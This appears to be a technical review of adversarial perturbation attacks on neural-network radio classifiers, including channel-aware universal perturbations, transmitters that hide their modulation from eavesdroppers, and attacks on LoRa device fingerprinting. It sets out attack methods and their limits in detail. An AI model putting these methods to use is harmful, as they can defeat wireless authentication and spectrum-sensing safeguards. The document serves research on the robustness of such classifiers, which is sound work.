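In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) tested perturbations on signals that were not used to compute them. They used the older algorithm to compute perturbations for VT-CNN2 from 50 random training signals, then tested them on 5,490 test signals, all at an SNR of 10 dB. They repeated this ten times with new samples and averaged the results.

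Their purpose was to test a defence that passes the network's internal features to a second classifier, which scores each modulation and rejects the signal if no score is high enough. The attacker knew about the defence and looked for perturbations that produced a wrong answer without triggering a rejection. At a PNR of 0 dB, accuracy was almost 20% higher with the defence than without it, but the defence also rejected 10% of the unperturbed signals that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

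### When the attacker knows the modulation

An attacker may know which modulation the victim will receive without knowing the samples. If the attacker is the transmitter, trying to confuse an eavesdropper, it chooses the modulation itself. A hostile attacker could listen first. In a scenario by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, such an attacker sits near the transmitter and assumes that the transmitter will keep the same modulation for a while.

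With this knowledge, the attacker can prepare a separate universal perturbation for each class, which avoids the limit on what a single fixed perturbation can achieve. Class-specific perturbations should also help at low power, because gradients from signals of one class are less likely to cancel than gradients from all classes.

*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) dismisses class-wise perturbations as a practical attack on images because the attacker does not know the true class when the model is in use. That objection does not apply to a transmitter disguising its own signal, since it knows which modulation it is using. The paper also found that a perturbation made for one class of images still fools the model on other classes very effectively, so an attacker who guesses the wrong class may still have some success.

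Li, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Intra-Class Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, proposed class-specific perturbations for hiding from eavesdroppers. Zhang, Fu and colleagues built theirs with a second neural network, the generator:

1. The generator receives random noise and the name of a modulation, and produces a perturbation.
2. A filter removes the frequencies outside the legitimate signal's band.
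3. The transmitter adds the perturbation to a signal of that modulation, and the sum passes through a simulated channel to the eavesdropper's classifier.
4. Training adjusts the generator to lower the classifier's confidence in the true modulation, while the classifier stays fixed.

With q for that confidence, the training loss is

(1 − ρ)(−log₁₀(1 − q)) + ρm

Here m measures how far the perturbation's average I and Q values are from zero, and ρ, set to 0.5, is the weight of this second goal. The logarithmic term is 1 when the classifier is 90% confident in the true modulation, 0.3 at 50%, and 0 at 0%. After training, the generator produces a library of perturbations for each modulation, and the transmitter can add them without calculating anything for the current message.

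The test used eight digital modulations and a channel with a direct path, a reflection arriving 0.3 microseconds later, and noise. At SNRs above about −8 dB, the class-specific perturbations lowered the eavesdropper's accuracy more than an ordinary universal perturbation did. Attacks computed from the exact signal lowered it further. The class-specific and ordinary universal perturbations had very similar energy relative to the signal, so extra power does not explain the advantage of knowing the class.

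Other differences between the attacks might explain the result. The generator was trained to handle the channel, while the ordinary perturbation came from the standard algorithm. The generator also put only about 8% of its perturbations' energy outside the signal's band, compared with at least 44% for the other attacks. An experimenter could measure the effect of the class alone by training the same generator without giving it the modulation class.

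Keeping the perturbation in the signal's band has practical advantages whether or not the attacker knows the class. Flowers and colleagues point out that receivers usually filter out interference from other frequencies, which also removes much of an ordinary perturbation. An in-band perturbation also changes slowly from sample to sample, so it should tolerate small delays better.

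## Unknown input compared with unknown channel

Sadeghi and Larsson added their universal perturbation directly to the classifier's input, so it arrived unchanged. Kim and colleagues attacked the same network, VT-CNN2, on the same dataset, but placed a simulated channel between the attacker and the receiver, first in a 2020 conference paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, and then in a longer study. Their first attacks use the exact input, channel and model, and later ones replace each of these with something an attacker could more plausibly have. In one version the attacker knows the channel but not the input, and in another the input but not the channel, so the results show which missing information weakened this attacker more.

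### Aiming through a known channel

In the simulation, the channel multiplies sample j of the perturbation by a complex number

h_j = K (d₀/d)^γ ψ f_j

The factor (d₀/d)^γ represents path loss, which grows with the distance d from attacker to receiver. Kim and colleagues set d to ten times the reference distance d₀, and γ to 2.7 to represent cellular radio in a city. The random factor ψ represents shadowing by obstacles, and f_j represents Rayleigh fading, the random change in a signal's strength and phase when many reflected copies of it add up at the receiver. The constant K is set to 1.

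Now treat each I/Q pair as one complex number, and write g_j for the loss gradient at sample j. To first order, a transmitted perturbation δ changes the loss by

Re Σ g_j* h_j δ_j

where Re takes the real part and the star reverses a number's phase. An attacker who ignores the channel makes δ_j proportional to g_j, and the sum becomes Σ |g_j|² Re(h_j). If all phases are equally likely, Re(h_j) is negative as often as positive, so most of the contributions cancel. This is the cosine rule for phase error again, with a different error on every sample. When Kim and colleagues sent Sadeghi and Larsson's input-specific attack through the channel, the classifier's accuracy at low PNR stayed close to its level without an attack.

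They tried three ways of correcting for a known channel:

- Channel inversion sends g_j / h_j, so that the perturbation arrives in exactly the intended direction.
- The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) attack sends a multiple of h_j* g_j / (|h_j|² + λ). This brings the received perturbation as close as possible to a scaled copy of the intended one, and the power limit determines λ.
- The maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack sends a multiple of h_j* g_j.

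In the targeted versions, g_j is the negative of the gradient for the label the attacker wants. As in Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, the attacker picks whichever of the ten wrong modulations needs the least power, but then transmits at full power.

All three methods correct the phase of every sample, but they divide the power differently. Suppose a signal has two samples with equal gradients, g = (1, 1), and the channel passes the first unchanged but reduces the second to a tenth of its amplitude. With a total power of 1, inversion puts 99% of the power into the second sample and raises the loss by 0.2. MRPP puts 99% into the first and raises the loss by 1.0. Inversion would need about 25 times the power, or 14 dB more, to match that increase.

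To first order, MRPP is the best possible choice, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum above is largest for a given transmitted power when δ_j is proportional to h_j* g_j. The channel leaves only the phases of an MRPP perturbation unaffected, although Kim and colleagues write that it leaves the direction unaffected. In the example, the received perturbation is 44 degrees away from the gradient, but the extra power that arrives more than makes up for this.

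The MMSE attack is the same as inversion when λ = 0 and approaches MRPP as λ grows. Kim and colleagues got better results when they scaled the intended perturbation by 1.2. This fits the calculation, because a larger intended perturbation under the same power limit requires a larger λ, which moves the attack towards MRPP.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues at an SNR of 10 dB, targeted inversion did much worse than targeted MRPP. An untargeted MRPP attack, which adds up several small gradient steps away from the true label, was the strongest attack at most power levels. Kim and colleagues explain that the untargeted attack can take any direction, while a targeted attack can choose from only ten.

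A perturbation built for one receiver's channel had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both with one transmission, Kim and colleagues added the two receivers' channel-corrected gradients and computed a single perturbation from the sum. This worked better than computing two perturbations separately and combining them, but the attacker must know both channels and both inputs.

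### Giving up the input, the channel and the model

Kim and colleagues also considered an attacker who does not know the exact input but does know the exact channel and has 40 labelled signals collected earlier at the receiver. The attacker computes an MRPP perturbation for each signal and transmits the first principal component of the 40 perturbations. This is Sadeghi and Larsson's method with a channel correction.

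The longer study also builds a universal perturbation with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses data to a short code and a decoder reconstructs the data from it:

1. Compute perturbations for 2,000 collected signals as if there were no channel, and train the autoencoder on them. The encoder reduces each perturbation from 256 numbers to four.
2. Encode 40 perturbations and average their codes.
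3. Decode the average into a single new perturbation.
4. Multiply each sample by h_j* and scale the result to the permitted power.

Averaging the perturbations themselves would cancel whatever they do not share. The decoder has learned what successful perturbations look like, so it may turn the average code into a signal that resembles one of them. This universal perturbation lowered accuracy more than the one from principal components. But the autoencoder learned from 2,000 signals and the principal components method used only 40, so the extra data could explain some or all of the difference.

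Kim and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the victim's exact input but not the exact channel. The attacker draws random channels from the correct distribution, computes a perturbation for each, and again sends their first principal component. In another version, the attacker knows neither the input nor the channel, and pairs each random channel with a different collected signal. In this version, the autoencoder did about as well as principal components.

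The last step replaces the victim's network with a substitute that the attacker trains. A substitute with the same architecture but different training data gave similar results to the attack with limited channel information. When the substitute had an extra hidden layer of 256 nodes, the attack at high PNR was only about as effective as one that ignores the channel.

| Attack | Input | Channel | Result at an SNR of 10 dB |
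|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted MRPP | Exact | Exact | Much stronger than targeted inversion |
| Targeted inversion | Exact | Exact | Weaker than the universal attacks with the exact channel, at least at high PNR |
| Universal, autoencoder | Collected signals | Exact | Strongest of the attacks with limited information |
| Universal, principal component | Collected signals | Exact | Weaker than the autoencoder version |
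| Known input, sampled channels | Exact | Distribution only | Weaker than the universal attacks with the exact channel |
| Universal with substitute network | Collected signals | Distribution only | Similar to the attack with limited channel information if the architecture matches |

Kim and colleagues conclude that knowing the channel matters more than knowing the exact input. In their simulation, the reason is visible in the first-order formula, where each term of the sum contains h_j as well as g_j. If the phases of the h_j are random and unknown, the gain averages zero whatever signal the attacker sends, even if they know the exact input and therefore every g_j. An attacker who knows the channel but not the input can still exploit whatever the gradients of different signals have in common.

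### Why an attacker with more knowledge did worse

At high PNR, both universal perturbations built for the exact channel beat targeted inversion, even though the targeted attacker knew the same channel and also the exact input. Still, knowing the input can't make an attacker's best attack worse, because the attacker can ignore the input and send the universal perturbation.

Targeted inversion makes poor use of what the attacker knows. In Rayleigh fading, about one sample in a hundred arrives with less than 1% of the average power. A window of 128 samples contains one such sample on average, and inversion puts much of its power into that sample. The universal perturbations use the MRPP correction, which puts their power where the channel is strong. Inversion is also limited to ten target directions, although the experiment counts any wrong output as a success.

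The comparison therefore mixes a difference in what the attacker knows with a difference in how well the attack uses the channel. Comparing the universal perturbation with an untargeted MRPP attack on the exact input, at the same transmitted power, would measure the effect of not having the input. Transmitted power has to be held equal because, at equal received power, inversion would match the ideal attack without a channel.

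### A channel that changes with every sample

The ranking also depends on how quickly the simulated channel changes. Kim and colleagues' formula gives each of the 128 samples its own fading value f_j. If all the values were equal, 1/h and h* would differ only by a positive constant factor, which disappears when the attacker scales the perturbation to the permitted power, so inversion and MRPP would be the same attack. The large difference between them shows that the simulated channel varied within a single window.

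Real channels rarely change so fast. At eight million samples per second, a window lasts 16 microseconds. A car at 30 metres per second moves half a millimetre in that time, but fading at 2.4 GHz changes noticeably only over centimetres. A diagonal channel matrix also leaves out the echoes that a real channel may have, which spread each sample over the ones that follow.

How much an attacker loses by not knowing the channel depends heavily on this choice. Take an attacker who has the exact input, sends the ideal perturbation for it and ignores the channel:

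- If every sample has its own random phase, the perturbation keeps on average 1/256 of the squared gain that it would have with perfect aim and the same received power. Random noise achieves the same.
- If all samples share one random phase, it keeps on average half of the squared gain, although for half of the possible phases it lowers the loss instead of raising it.

An attacker who knows the channel but not the input keeps a share equal to the average squared cosine between the universal perturbation and the gradients. If the phase changes with every sample, knowing the channel is more useful than knowing the input once that share exceeds 1/256. If the phase is constant, the share has to exceed one half, so the ranking might be reversed. This calculation is only first-order and counts a gain of either sign as useful, but it is a reason not to apply Kim and colleagues' conclusion to slowly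 changing channels without a new test.

If the phase is constant, an attacker who has a universal perturbation also does not need to know the phase. Repeating the perturbation with phase shifts of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees ensures that one repetition in four is within 45 degrees of the right phase and keeps at least 71% of its gain.

### What the simulated attacker still had

Even the versions with limited information assume the attacker knows a lot. The 40 collected signals come from the victim's own receiver, and the exact channel from attacker to receiver is also hard to get. The attacker can estimate the channel by listening to the victim, since the path is the same in both directions, but only if the victim sometimes transmits on the same frequency.

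Kim and colleagues mention synchronisation problems as a reason an attacker will not have the exact input, yet all their attacks assume that the perturbation is perfectly synchronised with the signal when it arrives. A timing error would matter more here than in Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment with circular shifts, because the attacker corrects each sample for a particular value of h_j, and a late sample would be subject to a different value.

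### An attacker who misjudges the distance

An attacker who knows only the channel's distribution may also have that distribution wrong. Sinha and Soysal tested this in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, using the same network and dataset, again at an SNR of 10 dB. They computed universal perturbations from 40 sample signals, applied the MRPP correction, and compared an attacker who knows the exact channel with one who knows only its distribution. The attacker who knows only the distribution did much worse, even when the assumed distribution was correct.

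They then let the second attacker assume a distance of 10 and a path loss exponent of 2.7 while the true values varied. The attacker who knows the exact channel adjusts the transmitted power so that the perturbation is as strong as the noise when it arrives. The other always sends the power that would be right at a distance of 10:

| True distance | Power needed | Power sent by the attacker who assumes 10 |
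|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 4 dB |
| 4 | −7 dB | 4 dB |
| 10 | 4 dB | 4 dB |
| 64 | 26 dB | 4 dB |
| 100 | 30 dB | 4 dB |

At a distance of 100, the perturbation is 26 dB too weak, a four-hundredth of the power it needs, and the attack fails. At a distance of 1, it is 28 dB too strong, so it fools the classifier but is easy to detect. A wrong path loss exponent has a similar effect. If the attacker assumes an exponent of 2.7 and the true value is 4.9, the perturbation is 22 dB too weak.

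Sinha and Soysal conclude that channel-aware attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of the distance. That is true for an attacker who must stay hidden. But in their model the distance changes only the strength of the perturbation, not its direction, so an attacker who does not mind being noticed can make up for an unknown distance by transmitting with more power than needed. To first order, extra power does not make up for unknown phases.

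They also note that the standard path loss formula describes a loss of power, and they take its square root to get the amplitude. Kim and colleagues' equation applies the formula directly to the amplitude. With Kim and colleagues' settings, this reduces the perturbation's power by 54 dB instead of 27 dB. All their attacks pass through the same channel, so the error should not change the attacks' ranking, but it makes the absolute power levels unreliable.

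### Training on the distribution of channels

Principal components summarise perturbations that the attacker has already computed for a few sampled channels. The attacker can instead include random channels in training. Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, did this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce signals and discriminator networks learn to tell them from reference signals. CDI stands for channel distribution information.

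In each training step, the generator turns random numbers into a perturbation, which passes through a channel drawn at random from the known distribution. The generator is trained to raise the loss of the victim's classifier. One discriminator compares the received perturbation with Gaussian noise, so that the generator learns to make perturbations that are hard to detect. A second discriminator compares the received perturbation with perturbations computed for the case without a channel. After training, the attacker can generate a new perturbation for every transmission.

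To cause the same drop in accuracy, this attack needed a PNR about 3 dB lower (about half the power) than two MRPP attacks whose attackers also knew only the channel's distribution. One MRPP attack used Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation, and the other used perturbations from a trained generator, following Bahramali and colleagues. The two performed about equally, so using a generator does not by itself explain the advantage. Sinha and Soysal attribute the improvement to how the channel enters the training. Their generator was trained on new random channels throughout, while the MRPP attacks relied on a limited set. A larger set might have narrowed the difference.

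The second discriminator is supposed to make the generator undo the statistical effects of the channel. But the generator never receives the actual channel, so it can't correct the phases of any particular one and can only learn signals that are effective across many channels. The attacker also knows the classifier, its training data and the path loss, so the experiment doesn't test the attack with the wrong distances that defeated the earlier one.

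*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also simulates rapid fading, with the channel taking an independent value for every transmitted symbol. It attacks radio links in which neural networks both encode and decode the message. Its generator receives the channel from attacker to receiver as input and adapts the perturbation to it. As a worst case, the paper assumes synchronised devices and a well-informed attacker. Only four of the 17 earlier attacks in its comparison include the attacker's channel.

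### Tests with real transmissions

On real radios, the attacker must handle timing and channel errors at once. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) presents RAFA, an attack designed for cases where the attacker is unsynchronised and the channel alters the perturbation. According to *Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), RAFA targets only preambles, the publicly known sequences at the start of a transmission. The attacker therefore knows what the transmitter sends during the attack, but not how the channel will change it.

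Chang and colleagues attacked neural networks that transmit images, video, speech or text. Their attacker knows neither the type of data nor the exact channel. They trained a generator on several surrogate models while randomly shifting its perturbations in time and rotating their phase, then transmitted the perturbations with software-defined radios. At the receiver, the perturbations had between a hundredth and a tenth of the signal's power. They lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio of received images, a standard measure of quality, by up to 8 dB, which corresponds to about a sixfold increase in squared error.

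This is much better evidence of a practical attack than a simulation with perfect timing. But it does not test Kim and colleagues' ranking, because the victim has a different task and the image-quality figure combines the effects of the unknown input, channel and timing.

In *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested perturbations against modulation classifiers in both simulated and physical channels. For channels that only add Gaussian noise, they combined the gradients from many random samples into one perturbation. For Rayleigh channels, where the samples differ much more, they first grouped similar samples and then optimised a perturbation for each group. Grouping should reduce the cancellation between channels with opposite phases, but the attacker must then know something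 about the current channel to pick the right perturbation, or try them in turn.

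## Attackers who know a related signal

An attacker who can't get the victim's exact input may still have the same transmission as received at another place or, if the attacker is the transmitter, the signal as it left the antenna. Either is more useful to the attacker than old recordings.

### The same transmission heard elsewhere

In their surrogate study, Kim and colleagues attacked a radio that transmits only when its classifier finds the band idle. The attacker waits for a background emitter to start transmitting, then tries to make the classifier output "noise" so that the victim transmits over the emitter. This is harder than making an idle band look busy, which added interference can do, because the attacker has to cancel a signal to hide it.

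The background emitter sends QPSK, and the classifier takes 16 I/Q samples at a time. All channels in the simulation have path loss, shadowing and Rayleigh fading. The attacker knows the channel from itself to the victim and corrects for it with the MRPP method. The emitter is at a distance of 1 from the victim, and the attacker tries seven positions:

- Four positions are at 0.5 from the emitter, and 0.5, 1, 1.12 or 1.5 from the victim.
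- Three more are at 0.5 from the victim, and 1, 1.12 or 1.5 from the emitter.

Moving the attacker away from the victim only increased the power it needed. Moving it away from the emitter made its surrogate a poorer copy of the victim's model, which lowered the highest success rate it could reach at any power. An attacker at a distance of 1 from the emitter trains on signals with the same distribution as the victim's, but an attacker at half that distance did better, perhaps because a stronger signal is easier to tell from noise during training. Halving the distance raises the received power by 16 dB in the simulation's path loss formula.

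In all these tests the attacker knew the victim's exact input, so they measure the quality of the surrogate. In one further test, the attacker instead computed the perturbation from the emitter's signal as the attacker itself received it. The success rate fell below that of every method in the comparison, and it fell further as the attacker used more power. Adding hidden layers to the surrogate made a negligible difference, so in this simulation having the wrong signal reduced the attacker's success much more than having the wrong architecture. Kim and colleagues published the success rates only as curves.

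### Why more power made the attack worse

A simple model explains how extra power can hurt. Suppose that the victim's classifier only measured received energy. Let s be the emitter's signal as the victim receives it, scaled to length 1, and let u be the attacker's reception, also scaled to length 1. The attacker sends a perturbation that arrives as −au. The victim then receives the energy

‖s − au‖² = 1 − 2ac + a²

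where c is the cosine of the angle between s and u. An attacker with the exact input has c = 1, and the energy is (1 − a)². It vanishes at a = 1, but at a = 2, which takes four times the power, it is back where it started.

This fits what Kim and colleagues saw when an attacker who knew the exact input always transmitted at full power. The success rate rose with the power limit and then fell. When the attacker could use the victim's own classifier to choose the power, the success rate levelled off instead of falling. Choosing the power with the surrogate gave poorer results than transmitting at full power.

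If c is less than 1, the attacker can at best reduce the energy to 1 − c², by choosing a = c. If c = 0, every perturbation adds energy, so increasing the power makes the attack less effective from the start, as in the test with the attacker's own reception.

Whether c was near zero depends on how the simulation modeled the channel gains. Each sample reaches the victim and the attacker through different gains. If these shift the phase of each sample independently, c averages zero. Kim and colleagues define the gains as complex numbers, which can shift phase, but their formula multiplies only positive factors for distance, shadowing and fading amplitude. With only positive gains, s and u would have matching phases, and c would be about π/4, or 0.79, before noise. An attacker could then remove about 60% of the energy, a reduction of 4 dB.

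The measured decline fits random phases better, but it does not prove that the simulation used them, because noise in the attacker's reception also lowers c and a neural network is not an energy detector.

The printed algorithm also leaves unclear what the simulation did. Its title refers to the attacker's reception, but its list of inputs and its gradient use the victim's. It starts searching for the right power only if the surrogate labels the attacker's reception "noise", whereas in the text the attacker acts when the label is "signal". When a trial perturbation already produces the output "noise", the search moves to higher powers instead of lower ones. These may be misprints. According to the text, the attacker in the last test replaces the victim's reception with its own throughout.

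### What the attacker would still need

In a real channel, the gain hardly changes during 16 samples. The attacker therefore receives a scaled and rotated copy of what the victim receives, plus noise, and is missing a single phase angle. If the attacker gets that angle wrong by more than 90 degrees, they reinforce the signal they meant to cancel.

The attacker can measure its own channel from the emitter and, when the victim transmits, the channel between itself and the victim. It cannot directly measure the channel from the emitter to the victim, because it controls neither end. It could try several phases in turn and see whether the victim starts transmitting, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

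Their simulation also leaves out delay. At eight million samples per second, 16 samples last two microseconds, so the victim's window closes before the perturbation arrives unless the emitter repeats itself or sends something predictable. A related signal would therefore be hard to use in practice even if its phase were right.

### A transmitter that hides its modulation

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal doesn't have this problem, because it can compute the perturbation before sending. *Communication without Interception* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) studies a transmitter that does this to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. An eavesdropper that can't identify the modulation is unlikely to decode the message or jam it selectively. The intended receiver has no information about the perturbation and decodes the signal as usual.

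The transmitter knows its signal x, but the eavesdropper's classifier receives x + z, where z is noise. Hameed and colleagues compared two attacks:

- The idealised attack computes the perturbation at x + z and adds it there, after the channel. Hameed and colleagues attribute this scheme to Sadeghi and Larsson and call it impractical.
- The practical attack computes the perturbation at x, adds it to x, and scales the sum back to the permitted power before transmission.

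Both attacks take 20 gradient steps and limit the perturbation to 7% of the signal's energy (a PSR of −11.5 dB). If the perturbation is perpendicular to the signal, the scaling in the practical attack causes a loss of only 0.3 dB. Almost the only difference between the attacks is therefore whether the attacker knows the noise, so this comparison isolates the effect of that knowledge much better than most in this field.

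The simulation has eight modulations and a channel that adds only Gaussian noise. The eavesdropper classifies blocks of 128 I/Q samples using a network that has two convolutional layers and is trained separately for each SNR.

Hameed and colleagues extended the study in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2020). At low SNRs, only the idealised attack noticeably reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy. The practical attack began to work at an SNR of about −5 dB and came closer to the idealised one as the SNR rose. Without noise, the two attacks are identical. Hameed and colleagues show the gap between the attacks only as curves, without exact figures.

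In the settings used by Hameed and colleagues, the noise is 14 times as strong as the perturbation at an SNR of 0 dB, and the two are equal only at 11.5 dB. This contradicts their explanation that the practical attack improves above 0 dB because the perturbation is stronger than the noise there. The attack starts to have an effect at −5 dB, where the noise is about 45 times as strong as the perturbation, so the gradient at the clean signal must still partly resemble the gradient at a very noisy version of it.

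For an SNR of 20 dB, Hameed and colleagues do give the accuracy of the eavesdropper for each modulation:

| Modulation | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy with the practical attack |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96% |
| PSK8 | 99% | 2% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 100% | 7% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 10% |
| QAM16 | 48% | 38% |
| QAM64 | 53% | 38% |

The eavesdropper's average accuracy falls from 87% to 33%, but the effect varies widely between modulation types. The attack makes PSK8 nearly unrecognisable and barely affects CPFSK, which encodes bits in the frequency of a continuous wave. The eavesdropper was already poor at telling QAM16 from QAM64, so its accuracy on those had less room to fall. A transmitter that uses CPFSK or BPSK would need a stronger perturbation to hide its modulation.

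Random noise with the same energy as the perturbation had almost no effect. Hameed and colleagues also computed perturbations on two substitute networks, one with the eavesdropper's architecture and one with a different architecture, and the two did about equally well. At medium SNRs, both came close to the practical attack computed on the eavesdropper's own network. At high SNRs, where the noise unknown to the transmitter was weaker, knowing the eavesdropper's network made the practical attack clearly better.

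### The cost to the intended receiver

The perturbation is additional noise to the intended receiver and can raise the bit error rate, the share of message bits that the receiver decodes wrongly. The transmitter must therefore limit the perturbation's power.

The perturbation's effect on the receiver's error rate depends mainly on how close together the modulation's points are. For QAM64, which uses 64 combinations of phase and amplitude, the perturbation raised the error rate severely even at high SNRs. For PSK8, which uses eight phases, the effect was like losing up to about 5 dB of SNR. In a test with an eavesdropper trained at 10 dB, the receiver decoded BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK without errors, even when the perturbation had four times its usual energy.

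Hameed and colleagues then included the bit error rate in the calculation. One version of the attack maximises

L(x + δ + z₂) − λ e(x + δ + z₁)

where L is the loss of the eavesdropper's classifier, e is the bit error rate at the intended receiver, and λ is the weight of the second goal. The noise terms z₁ and z₂ belong to the receiver and the eavesdropper. The transmitter doesn't know either of them, so it draws new random values at every step and looks for a perturbation that does well on average.

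The bit error rate has no useful gradient, because it counts errors and stays constant until another bit flips. Hameed and colleagues therefore estimated its slope by adding a small random vector to the signal, subtracting the same vector from the original signal, and comparing the number of errors in the two cases. They repeated this with 400 random vectors. A second version of the attack uses the same estimate to remove from each step the part that would change the bit error rate.

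At SNRs of 12 dB or more, both versions fooled the eavesdropper about as well as the simple attack and caused considerably fewer bit errors, as long as λ was large in the first version. With QAM64, the receiver still made many more errors than it did without a perturbation.

A stronger error-correcting code reduced the receiver's errors further. When half of the transmitted bits carried the message instead of two thirds, the receiver decoded even QAM64 without errors at SNRs of 16 dB or more, but the data rate fell by a quarter. The calculation also delays transmission because it processes 100 blocks together, so the transmitter must have all of them before it can send the first.

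The eavesdropper can respond by retraining its network. Hameed and colleagues did this with signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the clean signals and gradually adding noisier ones. The retrained network recognised more than 60% of signals even under the idealised attack, in which the transmitter knows the noise exactly. Part of the improvement came from having about 20 times as much training data, but the order of training also helped, since a network trained on the same data in random order was less robust. An eavesdropper can therefore gain more from better training than it loses when the transmitter learns the noise.

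### Noise, timing and frequency at the eavesdropper

In Hameed and colleagues' simulation, the eavesdropper's input differs from the transmitter's signal only by noise. Flowers and colleagues added timing and frequency errors, again for a transmitter that perturbs its own signal and knows the classifier.

They first tested single signals with a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB, repeating each test 1,000 times with new noise. For one BPSK signal, the perturbation fooled the classifier when there was no noise. At an SNR of 17 dB, where the noise was much weaker than the perturbation, the classifier was right in at least a quarter of the trials. Once the noise had about half the power of the perturbation, the classifier was right on average. For a QPSK signal, noise of similar strength made the classifier's scores vary more but did not restore the right answer. Noise did not have this effect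 at all on the 8PSK and QAM16 signals they tried.

These examples suggest that some perturbations cross the decision boundary by a much wider margin than others. The sample is too small to show whether the modulation itself is the cause.

Across many BPSK signals, a perturbation at a PSR of −4 dB (40% of the signal's power) lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 0% without noticeably increasing bit errors. This worked only at SNRs above 15 dB. At a more typical SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −8 dB, the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power (1.6 times as much) to keep the same bit error rate as without a perturbation.

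When Flowers and colleagues shifted the eavesdropper's window by four samples, accuracy rose by 20%, even though each element of the perturbation was still added to the signal sample it was computed for. The transmitter computes a separate perturbation for each block of 128 samples, so the shifted window contains 124 samples from one block and four from a neighbouring one.

Those four samples are only 3% of the window, so they can hardly explain the whole loss. A more likely reason is that the network's fully connected layers give each position its own weights. A shift therefore changes the gradient at a given signal sample, so the perturbation no longer matches it. Flowers and colleagues also noticed that one perturbed signal differed most from the original around the symbol centres, which could mean the classifier had learned something about symbol timing.

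An error in the eavesdropper's estimate of the carrier frequency rotates each sample a little further than the one before. If the error is 1% of the sample rate, the signal rotates 1.28 full turns over a window of 128 samples. The perturbation rotates with the signal, so the two stay aligned. But the network's gradient at the rotated signal may not be a rotated copy of the gradient that the transmitter used.

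The public dataset contains few such frequency errors, so Flowers and colleagues created a second dataset with errors of up to 1% in either direction. They conclude that modulation classifiers are vulnerable to over-the-air attacks, but that such receiver effects can significantly impair the attacks.

### Unknown preprocessing

To know the eavesdropper's exact input, a transmitter would need to know how the eavesdropper prepares the signal for classification, as well as the noise, timing and frequency error. Flowers and colleagues mention filters, as well as converters that round each sample to a limited number of levels. Their classifier also rescales every window to an average power of 1. If an unrelated perturbation is as strong as the signal, this rescaling reduces the signal's amplitude to 71% of what it was, and a stronger perturbation reduces it further.

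An attacker who doesn't know that the victim filters its input can waste power on frequencies the filter removes. Suppose that a perturbation follows the loss gradient exactly, that 44% of its energy lies outside the signal's band (the minimum for the conventional attacks in Zhang, Fu and colleagues' comparison), and that an ideal filter removes this part. To first order, 56% of the gain in loss remains. An attacker who knows about the filter can put all the power inside the band and keep 75% of the original gain (the square root of 56%). Without that knowledge, the attacker needs 1.8 times the power (2.5 dB more) to achieve the same gain.

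Converting the signal to frequencies before classification removes none of the perturbation, because the Fourier transform, with suitable scaling, preserves power and angles. An attacker who knows about the transform can treat it as the first layer of the network and compute the gradient through it. Otherwise, the attacker may train the surrogate on the raw samples, and the surrogate's gradient may then point in quite a different direction from the victim's.

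An eavesdropper could exploit this by running two classifiers, one on samples and one on frequencies, and accepting a result only if they agree. Suppose the two loss gradients have equal length and are perpendicular when both are expressed in terms of the received samples. A transmitter that knows both classifiers can point its perturbation halfway between the gradients, which gives 71% of the full gain on each, and it can recover the full gain by doubling its power. If it knows only one classifier, it gets no first-order gain on the other at any power. Real gradients may well point partly the same way, so the eavesdropper would have to measure the angle before relying on this defence.

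Hameed and colleagues tested one eavesdropper with very different preprocessing, a decision tree that classifies a signal through yes-or-no tests on expert-designed statistics. A decision tree has no gradient to follow, so the perturbations presumably came from a neural network. Under attack, the tree recognised fewer signals than the neural network at most SNRs and about as many at some high ones. In this case, the attacker's ignorance of the preprocessing did not protect the eavesdropper.

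## Device identification with a late or misaligned perturbation

Ma and colleagues attacked networks that recognise radio devices by small flaws in each device's oscillator, mixers and amplifiers, which is a lightweight way to authenticate small devices. The devices use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard.

Every LoRa packet begins with eight identical preambles, publicly known signals whose frequency changes at a steady rate. They help the receiver find the start of the packet, and the victim's network classifies only these preambles. The attacker therefore knows in advance what the input will look like, apart from the effects of the device's flaws, the channel and the noise, but doesn't know when the next packet will start.

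### Twenty radios and three kinds of network

Ma and colleagues recorded signals from two groups of ten devices in an office. The first group had five LoPy4 boards and five Dragino boards, and the second had ten LoPy4 boards. The receiver, a software-defined radio, was two metres from the transmitter with a clear line of sight.

The victim turns the preambles into a spectrogram, processes it to reduce the influence of the channel, and passes it to one of three networks. One is convolutional. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, are recurrent, so they read the spectrogram as a sequence and carry information from each step to the next. After training on 36,000 packets from each device in the first group, all three networks identified more than 92% of packets correctly, including packets from other days.

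The attacker computes a universal perturbation with the older, iterative algorithm. The attack is untargeted, and its success rates include the few packets that the network misclassifies even without the perturbation.

### The cost of using one perturbation for every packet

In the first comparison, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and its data. At a PSR of −40 dB, input-specific attacks fooled both the LSTM and the GRU on nearly 100% of packets. The universal perturbation, which uses the same signal for every packet, fooled the LSTM on about 80% and the GRU on about 60%.

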